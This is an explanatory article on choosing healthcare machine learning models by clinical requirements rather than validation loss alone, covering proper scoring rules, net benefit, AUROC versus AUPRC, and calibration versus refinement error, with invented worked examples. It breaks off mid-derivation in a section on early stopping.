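# Validation loss and clinical performance in healthcare machine learning

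## What validation loss is used for and what a clinic requires

Developers of machine learning models use validation loss to choose between candidate models. A training algorithm fits each candidate by making an error function, the training loss, as small as it can on one set of examples. The developer then computes the same function on examples that the algorithm did not fit. This value is the validation loss, and the developer usually keeps the candidate with the lowest one. In medicine, the candidates might be neural networks that read ultrasound videos, or models that estimate a patient's risk of cancer from health records.

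A clinic's requirements for such a model concern how it performs on patients, not its loss. For example, the clinic may need the model to find as many affected patients as it can while keeping false alarms under a low limit. Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond validation loss* that developers should select models using a metric based on the clinic's requirements. In their view, the medical literature has discussed such metrics mainly for reporting on models that have already been selected.

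### Data sets and the two choices

Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network or the splitting rules of a decision tree. The developer uses the validation set to compare candidate models, and uses the test set only after making every choice, to estimate how the chosen model will perform on new patients. When data are scarce, developers often replace the fixed validation set with cross-validation. They split the training data into several parts, train once with each part left out, and average the results on the left-out parts.

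Medical statisticians use the word "validation" differently, which causes some confusion. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that "internal validation" in medical statistics means an independent evaluation of the model already selected, not model selection.

One use of validation data is to choose hyperparameters, the settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* (Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, grid search. The developer lists some values for each hyperparameter, trains a model for every combination, scores each model by cross-validation and keeps the best.

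The other choice is the stopping point. A neural network makes many passes over the training data, called epochs, and training software can save the model's state after each one as a checkpoint. Late checkpoints may fit peculiarities of the training set that do not recur in new patients (overfitting), so the last checkpoint is not always the best. The developer can let training run to its planned end and pick a checkpoint afterwards, or use early stopping with "patience", which halts training once the validation number has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. Early stopping makes the validation number more important, because it also determines which checkpoints exist.

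### Training loss, selection criterion and target metric

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three quantities. The training loss is what the algorithm minimizes while fitting the parameters. The selection criterion, which the paper calls the "validation criterion", is what the developer uses to choose between candidate models. The target metric is what users will ultimately use to judge the chosen model. The same function can serve as all three, but it does not have to.

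The training loss usually has to be differentiable, because most training algorithms compute how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then move the parameters in the direction that lowers it. A count of correctly detected patients is unsuitable for these algorithms because most slight changes in the parameters leave it the same, and it jumps when a patient goes from missed to detected. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

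Unlike training, choosing among forty saved checkpoints does not require gradients. The developer computes a number for each checkpoint and picks the checkpoint with the best one. That number can be any function of the model's outputs, including a count of patients. The same is true of the metric used in a grid search and of the target metric, which nobody needs to optimize by gradient descent.

For classification the usual surrogate is cross-entropy, also called log loss. With two possible outcomes and N patients it is

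L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i has the condition and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the risk that the model predicts for that patient. Only one of the two terms is ever active. A patient who has the condition and received a predicted risk of 60% adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51, to the sum. Had the model predicted 2.5% for the same patient, the addition would be 3.69. The penalty grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty in the wrong outcome.

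### Why software reuses the training loss

Much of the common software also selects models by the loss function used in training, unless the developer intervenes. Delahunt and colleagues call this reuse "automatic" in frameworks such as PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. In Keras, another such library, *EarlyStopping* monitors validation loss by default. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a tool for training the large networks known as transformers, compares checkpoints by loss when the developer asks it to restore the best one and names no other metric. Its hyperparameter search likewise falls back on the loss. XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, defaults to a validation metric that matches the training objective, such as log loss for classification.

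Developers do not always tune models by validation loss. Grid search in the Python library scikit-learn scores classifiers by accuracy, the share of correct classifications, according to *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator*. In healthcare, Vereijken and colleagues report, developers commonly tune hyperparameters by the area under the ROC curve, a ranking measure explained below. Loss functions and selection criteria are easily confused. Vereijken and colleagues call all fifteen of the selection criteria they compare "loss functions", though they used a criterion such as recall only to choose between models that the algorithms had already fitted.

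Validation loss is the default partly because it is convenient. A software library can compute it for any model trained by minimizing a loss, but the library's developers cannot know what a particular clinic wants. Computing a clinical metric also takes extra work, since the model developer has to save the model's scores at each epoch and write code to evaluate them.

There is also a principled reason for using validation loss. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper score, meaning that its expected value is best only when the model reports the true probabilities. Scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* advises anyone who has chosen such a score to use it both for training and for comparing models. A model that gave every patient's true risk would serve all clinics equally well, however they used the risks. But real models all estimate the risks with some error, and their errors differ, so the model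 with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate where a given clinic needs accuracy. The same guide first recommends using the scoring function that comes with the task, if there is one, and a clinic with a written requirement has arguably supplied one.

### The clinical measures on 1,000 patients

The table illustrates the terms clinics use to state their requirements, with invented results for 1,000 people whom a clinic screens for a condition. The model sorts them into four groups by predicted risk. The two right-hand columns show what happens if the clinic flags everyone in a given row and the rows above it for further examination.

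| Predicted risk | Patients with the condition | Patients without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 30% | 97.8% |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 60% | 90% |
| 10% | 25 | 225 | 85% | 65% |
| 2.5% | 15 | 585 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 900 | | |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The decision threshold is the predicted risk at which the clinic starts to act. If the clinic sets it at 30%, it flags 150 people, of whom 60 have the condition (true positives) and 90 do not (false positives). It does not flag the other 850, of whom 40 have the condition (false negatives) and 810 do not (true negatives).

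Sensitivity, which machine learning papers often call recall, is the share of affected patients the clinic flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of unaffected patients it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. The predictive values start from the model's result instead of the patient's true state. The positive predictive value (precision) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 60 of 150, or 40%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, 810 of 850, or about 95%.

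Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. If the same model were used, with the same sensitivity and specificity, in a population where only 1% have the condition, it would flag 6 affected and 99 unaffected people in every 1,000. Its positive predictive value would drop from 40% to under 6%.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, as the table shows. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this tradeoff across all possible thresholds, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUC of 0.5,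 and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUC of 1. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.82.

AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the predicted risks rank affected patients above unaffected ones. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated because the two match in every row. For example, of the 50 people given a risk of 60%, 30 have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues treat discrimination and calibration as separate domains of performance, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The journal version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that studies always report both, along with a measure of clinical utility.

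Cross-entropy depends on both discrimination and calibration. It is 0.246 for the model in the table and 0.325 for a useless model that gives every patient a risk of 10%. If a second model halves every predicted risk, to 30%, 15%, 5% and 1.25%, the order of the patients stays the same, so discrimination is unchanged and the AUC remains 0.82. Calibration is much worse, however, and the cross-entropy rises to 0.271.

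### How a clinical requirement reads

A typical requirement is at least 90% specificity per patient, with sensitivity as high as possible. Delahunt and colleagues used a 90% specificity minimum in a project to detect twin pregnancies by ultrasound. The minimum limits unnecessary follow-up. Among the 900 unaffected people in the table, it allows up to 90 false positives, and each percentage point below it would send nine more of them for examination. Many models score single images or video clips, so those scores have to be combined for each patient before per-patient specificity and sensitivity can be calculated.

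Other requirements fix the sensitivity and then assess the specificity. Delahunt and colleagues cite a tuberculosis screening guideline that fixes sensitivity at 90%. Official bodies set out such requirements in target product profiles, which specify for developers what a new test must achieve. The World Health Organization issued its first profiles for tuberculosis tests in 2014 and later updated those for screening (WHO, 2025).

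Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed floors, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%, because the same floor can imply very different decision thresholds, depending on prevalence and the model's specificity. They prefer to start from the harm of each kind of error. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons often operate more extensively when the predicted risk is at least 10%. Of ten patients at exactly that risk, one has cancer, so the threshold amounts to accepting nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each one needed. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same decision.

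The table shows that the objection matters in practice. A clinic that requires 90% specificity flags 150 people. A clinic that chooses to act on any risk above 5% flags 400 and finds 25 more of the affected patients, but its specificity is 65%. Both criteria are clinical requirements, but a developer who selects models for one clinic may choose badly for the other.

Validation loss can rank models differently from either kind of requirement. A developer who selects by validation loss would choose the original model over the one with the halved risks. For the clinic with the 90% floor, the two models are equally good if it lowers its threshold from 30% to 15% for the halved risks, because it then flags the same 150 people. If it leaves the threshold at 30%, it flags only the top 50 and its sensitivity falls to 30%.

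In that example, the worse model at least does not have the lower validation loss. The cases where it does are harder, and they raise two questions. When do validation loss and a clinical requirement rank candidate models differently? And when they do, does selecting by the requirement yield a model that performs better on new patients? It does not necessarily do so, because the validation set may be too small to rank the models reliably. With only thirty affected patients, sensitivity changes by more than three percentage points whenever one patient's score crosses the threshold, so a model may rank first by chance.

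## Cross-entropy counts decisions that the clinic never faces

A clinic acts at one decision threshold or a narrow range of them. Log loss (cross-entropy) adds up a model's errors over all thresholds, including many at which no clinician would act. So one model can have a lower validation loss than another because it does better on decisions the clinic will never make. This can happen even when both models are perfectly calibrated and the validation set is very large.

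### Proper scoring rules

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true risk gives the lowest expected penalty. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly so, other predictions can tie with the true risk. If a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p, the expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is zero only at its minimum, p = q. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper. A prediction 0.1 above or below the true risk raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, as Hoessly (2026) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*.

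Two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect models differently. In one of Hoessly's examples, a patient has a true risk of 10%, and one model predicts 0% while another predicts 25%. The 0% prediction has the better expected Brier score (0.1 against 0.1125), but its expected log loss is infinite, against 0.40 for the 25% prediction. The choice between models therefore depends on how each score weights their errors.

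### Log loss as a total over thresholds

Suppose a clinic acts when the predicted risk is at least c. That is the right policy if a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, because the expected costs of acting and not acting are then equal at a risk of exactly c. With a threshold of 10%, for example, a missed case costs 0.9 and a false alarm 0.1. The clinic's average cost per patient is

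R(c) = c · FP(c)/n + (1 − c) · FN(c)/n

where FP(c) and FN(c) are the numbers of false positives and false negatives at that threshold, among n patients. Both of the scores above are totals of this cost over every threshold from 0 to 1:

Log loss = ∫₀¹ R(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc

Brier score = 2 ∫₀¹ R(c) dc

This is the Schervish representation, after the statistician Mark Schervish, who in 1989 read such integrals as collections of yes-or-no decisions with different costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the integral itself to work by Shuford and others in 1966. (Their formula for the Brier score omits the factor of 2, which does not affect how models rank.)

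The formula for log loss can be checked with one patient who has the disease and a predicted risk of p. The clinic misses this patient at every threshold c above p, with a penalty of 1 − c. Dividing the penalty by c(1 − c) leaves 1/c, and the integral of 1/c from p to 1 is −ln p, which is the patient's term in the cross-entropy formula. For a patient without the disease, the errors occur at thresholds up to p, with a penalty of c, and the same steps give −ln(1 − p).

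The calculation also shows how much of a penalty comes from each range of thresholds. An affected patient with a predicted risk of 2.5% adds 3.69 to the sum, of which 0.69 comes from thresholds between 2.5% and 5%, 1.39 from those between 5% and 20%, and 1.61 from those above 20%. For a clinic that acts at 10%, only the missed patient matters, but nearly half of the penalty comes from thresholds at least twice as high as the clinic's.

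The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives extra weight to those near 0 and 1. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, ln(c/(1 − c)), so thresholds from 1% to 10% carry as much weight as those from 10% to 55%. This suits medicine better in one respect, since clinicians often act at low risks. But log loss also gives weight to thresholds as low as one in a million and to thresholds close to 100%.

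### Net benefit and the threshold probability

A measure for a single clinic needs only that clinic's threshold, which depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be a patient's risk of having the disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when pB exceeds (1 − p)H. *Applicability Area* (Liu, Wei and Lehmann, 2023) derives from this that p must exceed H/(H + B). This break-even risk is the threshold probability, pt, and its odds, pt/(1 − pt), equal H/B.

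*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Clinicians may find it easier to name such a threshold than to quantify the two harms directly.

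Net benefit uses these odds to put both kinds of result on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · pt/(1 − pt)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A useful model has to beat both acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and acting on everybody, which can have a positive net benefit when the condition is common or the threshold is low. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold over the range that clinicians consider reasonable. At any single threshold c, net benefit equals the prevalence minus R(c)/(1 − c), so the model with the higher net benefit is always the one with the lower cost R(c) in the log loss integral. Log loss can rank models differently only because it also includes the other thresholds.

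### Two calibrated models that the two measures rank differently

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and two models sort the same patients into groups.

| Model | Predicted risk | Patients | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50 | 49 |
| A | 5.4% | 950 | 51 |
| B | 24% | 400 | 96 |
| B | 0.67% | 600 | 4 |

Both models are calibrated. Model A resembles a highly specific laboratory marker that is present in about half of all cases. Model B is more like a broad symptom checklist that catches nearly everyone with the condition but also flags many people without it.

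Model A has the lower log loss, 0.204 against 0.244, and the better Brier score. A developer who selects by validation loss would choose it. But suppose the clinic acts at a risk of 10%, so that one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. Of every 1,000 patients, model A flags 50, and the net benefit is 0.049 − 0.001 × 1/9, or 0.049. Model B flags 400, and the net benefit is 0.096 − 0.304 × 1/9, or 0.062. Model B finds 47 more affected patients but also produces 303 more false positives, which count as much as about 34 missed cases. The clinic is therefore better off with model B by the equivalent of 13 true positives per 1,000 patients.

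Splitting the log loss integral by threshold explains the reversal (figures rounded).

| Thresholds | Part of A's log loss | Part of B's log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.4% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| 13.4% to 24% | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 24% to 100% | 0.077 | 0.143 |
| All | 0.204 | 0.244 |

The net benefits of models A and B cross at a threshold of 13.4%. B is at least as good as A at every lower threshold. A's lead in log loss comes entirely from higher thresholds, and mostly from those above 24%, where B flags nobody. Recalibration cannot help, because both models are already calibrated.

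Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) found the same kind of reversal with the Brier score in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They compared two hypothetical tests for cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, in a population where 20% have it. One test had 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the other had 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The more sensitive test is preferable because missing the spread leads to a recurrence, whereas removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test had a net benefit of 0.169. The specific test had a net benefit of 0.098, which was worse than operating on everyone (0.158). Yet the specific test had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, even when both tests gave calibrated risks.

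The two ROC curves cross in each of these constructed cases, but those of real candidates may not. If two models are calibrated and one has the higher ROC curve throughout, it also has the higher net benefit at every threshold, except for ties, and log loss and the Brier score will favour it too. A developer comparing calibrated candidates can check for this mechanism by plotting their ROC curves.

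### Restricting log loss to plausible thresholds

Clinicians can rarely name one exact threshold, but they can often rule out most of them. Flores and colleagues therefore propose a bounded-threshold log loss, which averages the cost R(c) over a chosen band of thresholds from a to b. It takes four steps:

1. Replace every predicted risk below a by a, and every one above b by b.
2. Compute the log loss of these clipped risks.
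3. Subtract the log loss that a perfect model would have after the same clipping, with b for every patient who has the condition and a for every patient who does not.
4. Divide by the width of the band in log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a)).

Clipping removes differences between models that matter only at thresholds outside the band. If the band ends at 20%, predicted risks of 24% and 98% both become 20%, because a clinic with any threshold up to 20% would treat the two patients alike. The score remains proper but not strictly proper, because all predictions beyond the same end of the band receive the same score for a given outcome.

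Model B scores better than model A for thresholds from 5% to 20%, with 0.037 against 0.045. When the range is extended to 40%, model A scores better, with 0.042 against 0.049. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds spanning this wider range for the ovarian tumor model described earlier. The developer therefore has to choose a range before computing a bounded score, and the choice of model can depend on where that range ends.

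Flores and colleagues tested the method on the decision to offer tamoxifen, which can prevent breast cancer in women at raised risk. Guidelines differ on whether to offer it from a risk of 1.66% or 3%. Using data from a US breast cancer screening consortium, the researchers compared two logistic regression models with two XGBoost models, one of which used an internal decision threshold of 2% in training. That model had by far the worst log loss, 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others, and its AUC was not the best either. But it had the best bounded log loss between 1.66% and 3%, at 0.0123 against 0.0153 for each of the other three. The ranking held when the researchers moderately changed the ends of that range. The study shows that the choice of score can change which model a developer selects, although it used the bounded score both to select the model and to judge it.

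*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the relative weight of the errors and averages over a range of prevalences, for models that will serve populations with different rates of disease.

### What AUC averages over

AUC, which developers often use when they distrust log loss, also averages over many operating points. It equals the average sensitivity across all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. A clinic that requires at least 90% specificity can use only false positive rates up to 10%, so it cannot operate in nine tenths of the range that AUC averages over.

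AUC can also be written in terms of costs, following a result that the statistician David Hand published in 2009. For a calibrated model and a prevalence of π,

AUC = 1 − (average of R(c)) / (2π(1 − π))

where the thresholds c in the average are the model's own predicted risks, one for each patient. For model A, 95% of the weight therefore falls on a threshold of 5.4% and 5% on a threshold of 98%. For model B, 60% falls on 0.67% and 40% on 24%. AUC compares the two models on different decisions, none of which is the clinic's decision at 10%.

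Model B has a higher AUC than model A (0.81 versus 0.74), and it also happens to be the better model for the clinic that acts at 10%. But a second clinic might act only at 50%, perhaps because the treatment is dangerous. Model B would flag none of its patients, for a net benefit of zero. Model A would find 49 of the 100 affected patients with one false alarm, for a net benefit of 0.048. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so choosing by AUC would give this clinic the wrong model.

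In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) defend AUC against Hand, arguing that a measure can be judged only together with how users set their thresholds. They compare a naive Bayes model, which had the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67), with a decision tree, which had the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). The tree had the lower expected loss (0.231 against 0.328) when users set the threshold on predicted risk according to the costs of errors, but naive Bayes had the lower loss (0.188 against 0.248) when they used those costs to decide what share of cases to flag. AUC suits users who choose what share of cases to flag, but it is a poor fit for clinics that decide about each patient separately. Flores and colleagues likewise recommend AUC where the number of patients who can receive care depends on a varying capacity, such as the number of intensive care beds.

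Liu and colleagues trained 40 models on a diabetes data set, and the best model by their utility measure ranked only 23rd by AUC. Their measure is based on the range of disease probabilities where using a model beats treating everyone or no one. However, that measure also covers many hypothetical clinics, so the result does not show which model any particular clinic should use.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC for rare conditions

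Many developers believe that AUC (called AUROC in this debate) is misleading when a condition is rare, and that they should instead use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. A 2026 guide, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, still teaches this view, on the grounds that a large number of false positives can amount to a low false positive rate when there are very many unaffected patients. Saito and Rehmsmeier made a similar case in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). This belief directly affects model selection. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes a model for three-dimensional medical scans whose developers kept the classifier with the highest AUPRC on the validation set because many abnormalities are rare.

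In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. They generated scores for classifiers of fixed skill on sets of 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. AUROC stayed constant while AUPRC changed drastically, so rarity does not inflate AUROC. Positive predictive value does fall when positives are rare, as in the earlier example with 1% prevalence, but it can be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

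For model selection the more important question is which errors each measure emphasizes, since all candidates face the same validation patients. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, answer it with two formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen patient with the condition, and FPR(t) the false positive rate at that score. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

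AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The divisor P(score > t) is the share of all patients who score above t. It is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count for more in AUPRC. If a model ranks an unaffected patient just above an affected one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the higher they rank.

Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, is 0.53 for model A and 0.23 for model B, so AUPRC ranks them in the opposite order to AUROC. Prevalence is 10% in both cases, so it can't determine which measure is right. The clinic that acts at a 10% threshold needs B, and the one that acts at 50% needs A. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for uses such as early cancer screening, where missed cases do serious harm. They reserve AUPRC for uses where false positives are far worse than missed cases,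 such as choosing which molecules to test in expensive experiments.

They also warn that selecting by AUPRC can favor groups where the condition is more common. In simulations with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved AUPRC mainly helped the higher-prevalence group. Under the more realistic of two procedures, the ranking of patients in the lower-prevalence group got worse. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew as the prevalences diverged. The belief in AUPRC nonetheless remains common. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that stated it, 167 of them without citing any source.

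AUROC still has the weakness of covering the whole curve. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose ROC curves crossed. Full AUROC could not distinguish them, but the area up to a false positive rate of 10% did. The sliver AUC of Delahunt and colleagues, covered later, is a partial area of this kind.

### Proper and improper measures in the clinical guidance

Van Calster and colleagues tested whether each of 32 performance measures is proper, and whether it either describes statistical performance alone or weighs the consequences of errors correctly. According to the 2025 journal version, 17 measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, passes neither. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, while AUROC and net benefit are "semi-proper", meaning proper but not strictly so. Halving the risks in the earlier example, for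 instance, left AUROC unchanged.

Accuracy, F1, sensitivity and specificity are improper at most thresholds that clinics use, so a model with wrong risks can score better than one with the true risks. The researchers showed this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, on 894 women. It had underestimated their risks, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. After recalibration, the Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, and net benefit at the 10% threshold barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. But accuracy at that threshold fell from 79% to 69% because the higher predicted risks led to more false positives, so a developer selecting by accuracy would have kept the miscalibrated version.

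The guidance advises against both AUPRC and partial areas under the ROC curve. AUPRC leaves out true negatives, which usually matter in medicine, and partial areas rely on the fixed floors for sensitivity or specificity that the researchers object to. However, the guidance is mainly about reporting on a finished model. It says strictly proper measures such as log loss become more interesting when the task is to choose between models.

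### When clinics and patients have different thresholds

Developers have the strongest reason to keep a full proper score when they do not know who will use the model. Net benefit at 10% depends only on which patients fall above and below 10%. Model B would keep the same net benefit if it reported 11% for everyone in its upper group and 9% for everyone else. Those numbers would be useless to a clinic with a threshold of 5%, which would have to flag everyone. Log loss would penalize the change because it takes other thresholds into account.

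Thresholds can also vary within a clinic. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. For such cases, Flores and colleagues prefer averaging the cost R(c) to averaging net benefit. Net benefit counts every true positive as one unit, even for a patient who dreads the treatment and so gains less from it. In R(c), the gain from catching a case is 1 − c, which shrinks as the patient's threshold rises. Their argument assumes that untreated disease is equally bad for everyone.

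Evaluating models over too narrow a range of thresholds may be the more common fault in machine learning research. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, which corresponds to a single threshold of 50%. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule such as log loss or the Brier score.

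Developers can also report a full score and a clinical one together. Hoessly recommends supplementing the Brier score with measures of calibration and clinical utility, and the same reasoning applies to log loss. If a developer reported the decision curves of models A and B alongside their log losses, each clinic could see that the curves cross at 13.4% and choose the better model for its own threshold.

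## Validation loss can rise while the ranking of patients improves

Models A and B in the last example were perfectly calibrated, but many neural networks become overconfident as training continues. They give risks closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify, and log loss penalizes this heavily. Validation loss can therefore rise while the model gets better at ranking patients. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss then loses that improvement.

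### A worked case of overconfidence

Suppose a validation set contains 50 patients with a condition and 50 without it. A model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 for 90 of the 100 patients and 0.1 for the other 10, and its errors fall equally on the two groups. It therefore assigns a risk of 90% to 50 patients, of whom 45 have the condition, and a risk of 10% to the other 50, of whom 5 have it. The model is calibrated, its AUC is 0.90, and its mean log loss is

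0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.325

A neural network usually computes a risk p from its logit, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit is 2.2 for a risk of 90% and −2.2 for a risk of 10%. Tripling every logit turns 90% into 99.86% and 10% into 0.14%. No patient changes rank, so the AUC is still 0.90, but the log loss rises to 0.661. The loss on each of the ten wrong predictions rises from 2.30 to 6.59, while the loss on each right one falls by only 0.10. The tripled model's log loss is only slightly better than the 0.693 of an uninformative model that gives everyone a risk of 50%. Dividing the logits by three brings the loss back to 0.325.

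Suppose training continues and a later checkpoint gets 94 of the 100 patients right, but with the same extreme probabilities as the tripled model.

| Checkpoint | Patients right | Probability given to the favored outcome | AUC | Log loss | Log loss after the best rescaling of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Early, logits tripled | 90 | 99.86% | 0.90 | 0.661 | 0.325 |
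| Late | 94 | 99.86% | 0.94 | 0.397 | 0.227 |

The late checkpoint ranks patients better than the early one but has a higher validation loss, so a developer who compared the two losses would keep the early checkpoint. Dividing the late checkpoint's logits by about 2.4 lowers its confidence to 94%, which matches how often it is right, and reduces its loss to 0.227.

### Calibration error and refinement error

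The expected value of any proper score splits into two parts. Take all patients who receive the same predicted risk p, and let c be the share of them who have the condition. Then

Expected loss = E[d(p, c)] + E[e(c)]

where E is the average over patients. For log loss, the two functions are

d(p, c) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

e(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

For the Brier score they are simpler: d(p, c) = (p − c)² and e(c) = c(1 − c).

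The first part is the calibration error, which is zero when every predicted risk matches the observed frequency. The second is the refinement error, which depends only on how well the model's scores separate patients into groups with different frequencies. It is zero if every group contains only affected or only unaffected patients, and largest if all groups have the same frequency. For the tripled model above, the calibration error is 0.335 and the refinement error is 0.325. For the late checkpoint, they are 0.170 and 0.227.

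Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that the refinement error equals the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. If f is the model and g is any function that replaces one predicted risk by another,

Refinement error = min over g of Loss(g(f))

Calibration error = Loss(f) − min over g of Loss(g(f))

By the definition of a proper score, the best recalibration function g replaces each predicted risk with c, the frequency of the outcome among the patients who received that prediction. A developer can therefore estimate refinement error in practice by fitting a recalibration function and measuring the loss that remains. The alternative method, which sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and estimates a frequency in each, gives biased results.

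Recalibration cannot reduce refinement error, because it adds no information about the patients. The error stays the same if different predicted risks remain different after recalibration, and may increase if some become equal. For example, giving every patient the average risk produces a calibrated model that does not separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Refinement error and AUC both describe discrimination, but they can rank models differently. The log losses of models A and B consist entirely of refinement error, so A, which has the lower log loss, also has the lower refinement error, even though B has the higher AUC.

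### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

In practice a developer has to choose g from a limited family of functions, since an unrestricted one would simply memorize the validation outcomes. Temperature scaling uses a single number, the temperature T, and divides every logit by it:

new risk = σ(logit / T)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit back into a probability. The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With two outcomes, changing T never changes the order in which the model ranks patients.

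Temperature scaling never moves a risk across 50%, so it cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. For example, it could not repair the model in the first section, whose risks were all half what they should be, because 30% would have to become 60%. Berta and colleagues note that an intercept is necessary when the two outcomes are not equally common, as is usual in medicine. Platt scaling adds an intercept by replacing the logit with a × logit + b, and it also preserves the ranking as long as a is positive.

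Isotonic regression can correct many more shapes of error. It fits the non-decreasing function with the lowest loss on the calibration data, which is a step function that groups patients with neighboring scores and assigns each group one risk. However, it overfits small samples more easily and creates ties between patients. It can also predict risks of exactly 0% or 100%, and the log loss becomes infinite if even one of these predictions is wrong.

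*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, compares dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. For two-outcome problems, Platt scaling on the logits and two similar logistic methods did best on average. Plain isotonic regression did worse than a smoothed version. How much recalibration helped depended on the model. In 13 image experiments, eight of them with breast ultrasound or pneumonia images, more than 80% of the methods did better than the uncalibrated predictions. For classical models on tabular data, such as logistic regression and tree ensembles, no method consistently improved on the original predictions. Overconfidence is therefore a more likely explanation for a rising validation loss in an image network than in a logistic regression on health records.

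### Why the two errors reach their minima at different epochs

Berta and colleagues analyze a simple case in which confidence and skill are separate quantities. Half of the patients have the condition. Their measurements x follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centered on μ, and those of the other half follow one centered on −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The true risk is then σ(w*ᵀx), where the ideal weights are w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ. A fitted model uses its own weights w and predicts σ(wᵀx). Two numbers describe it:

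confidence = √(wᵀΣw)

expertise = wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw)

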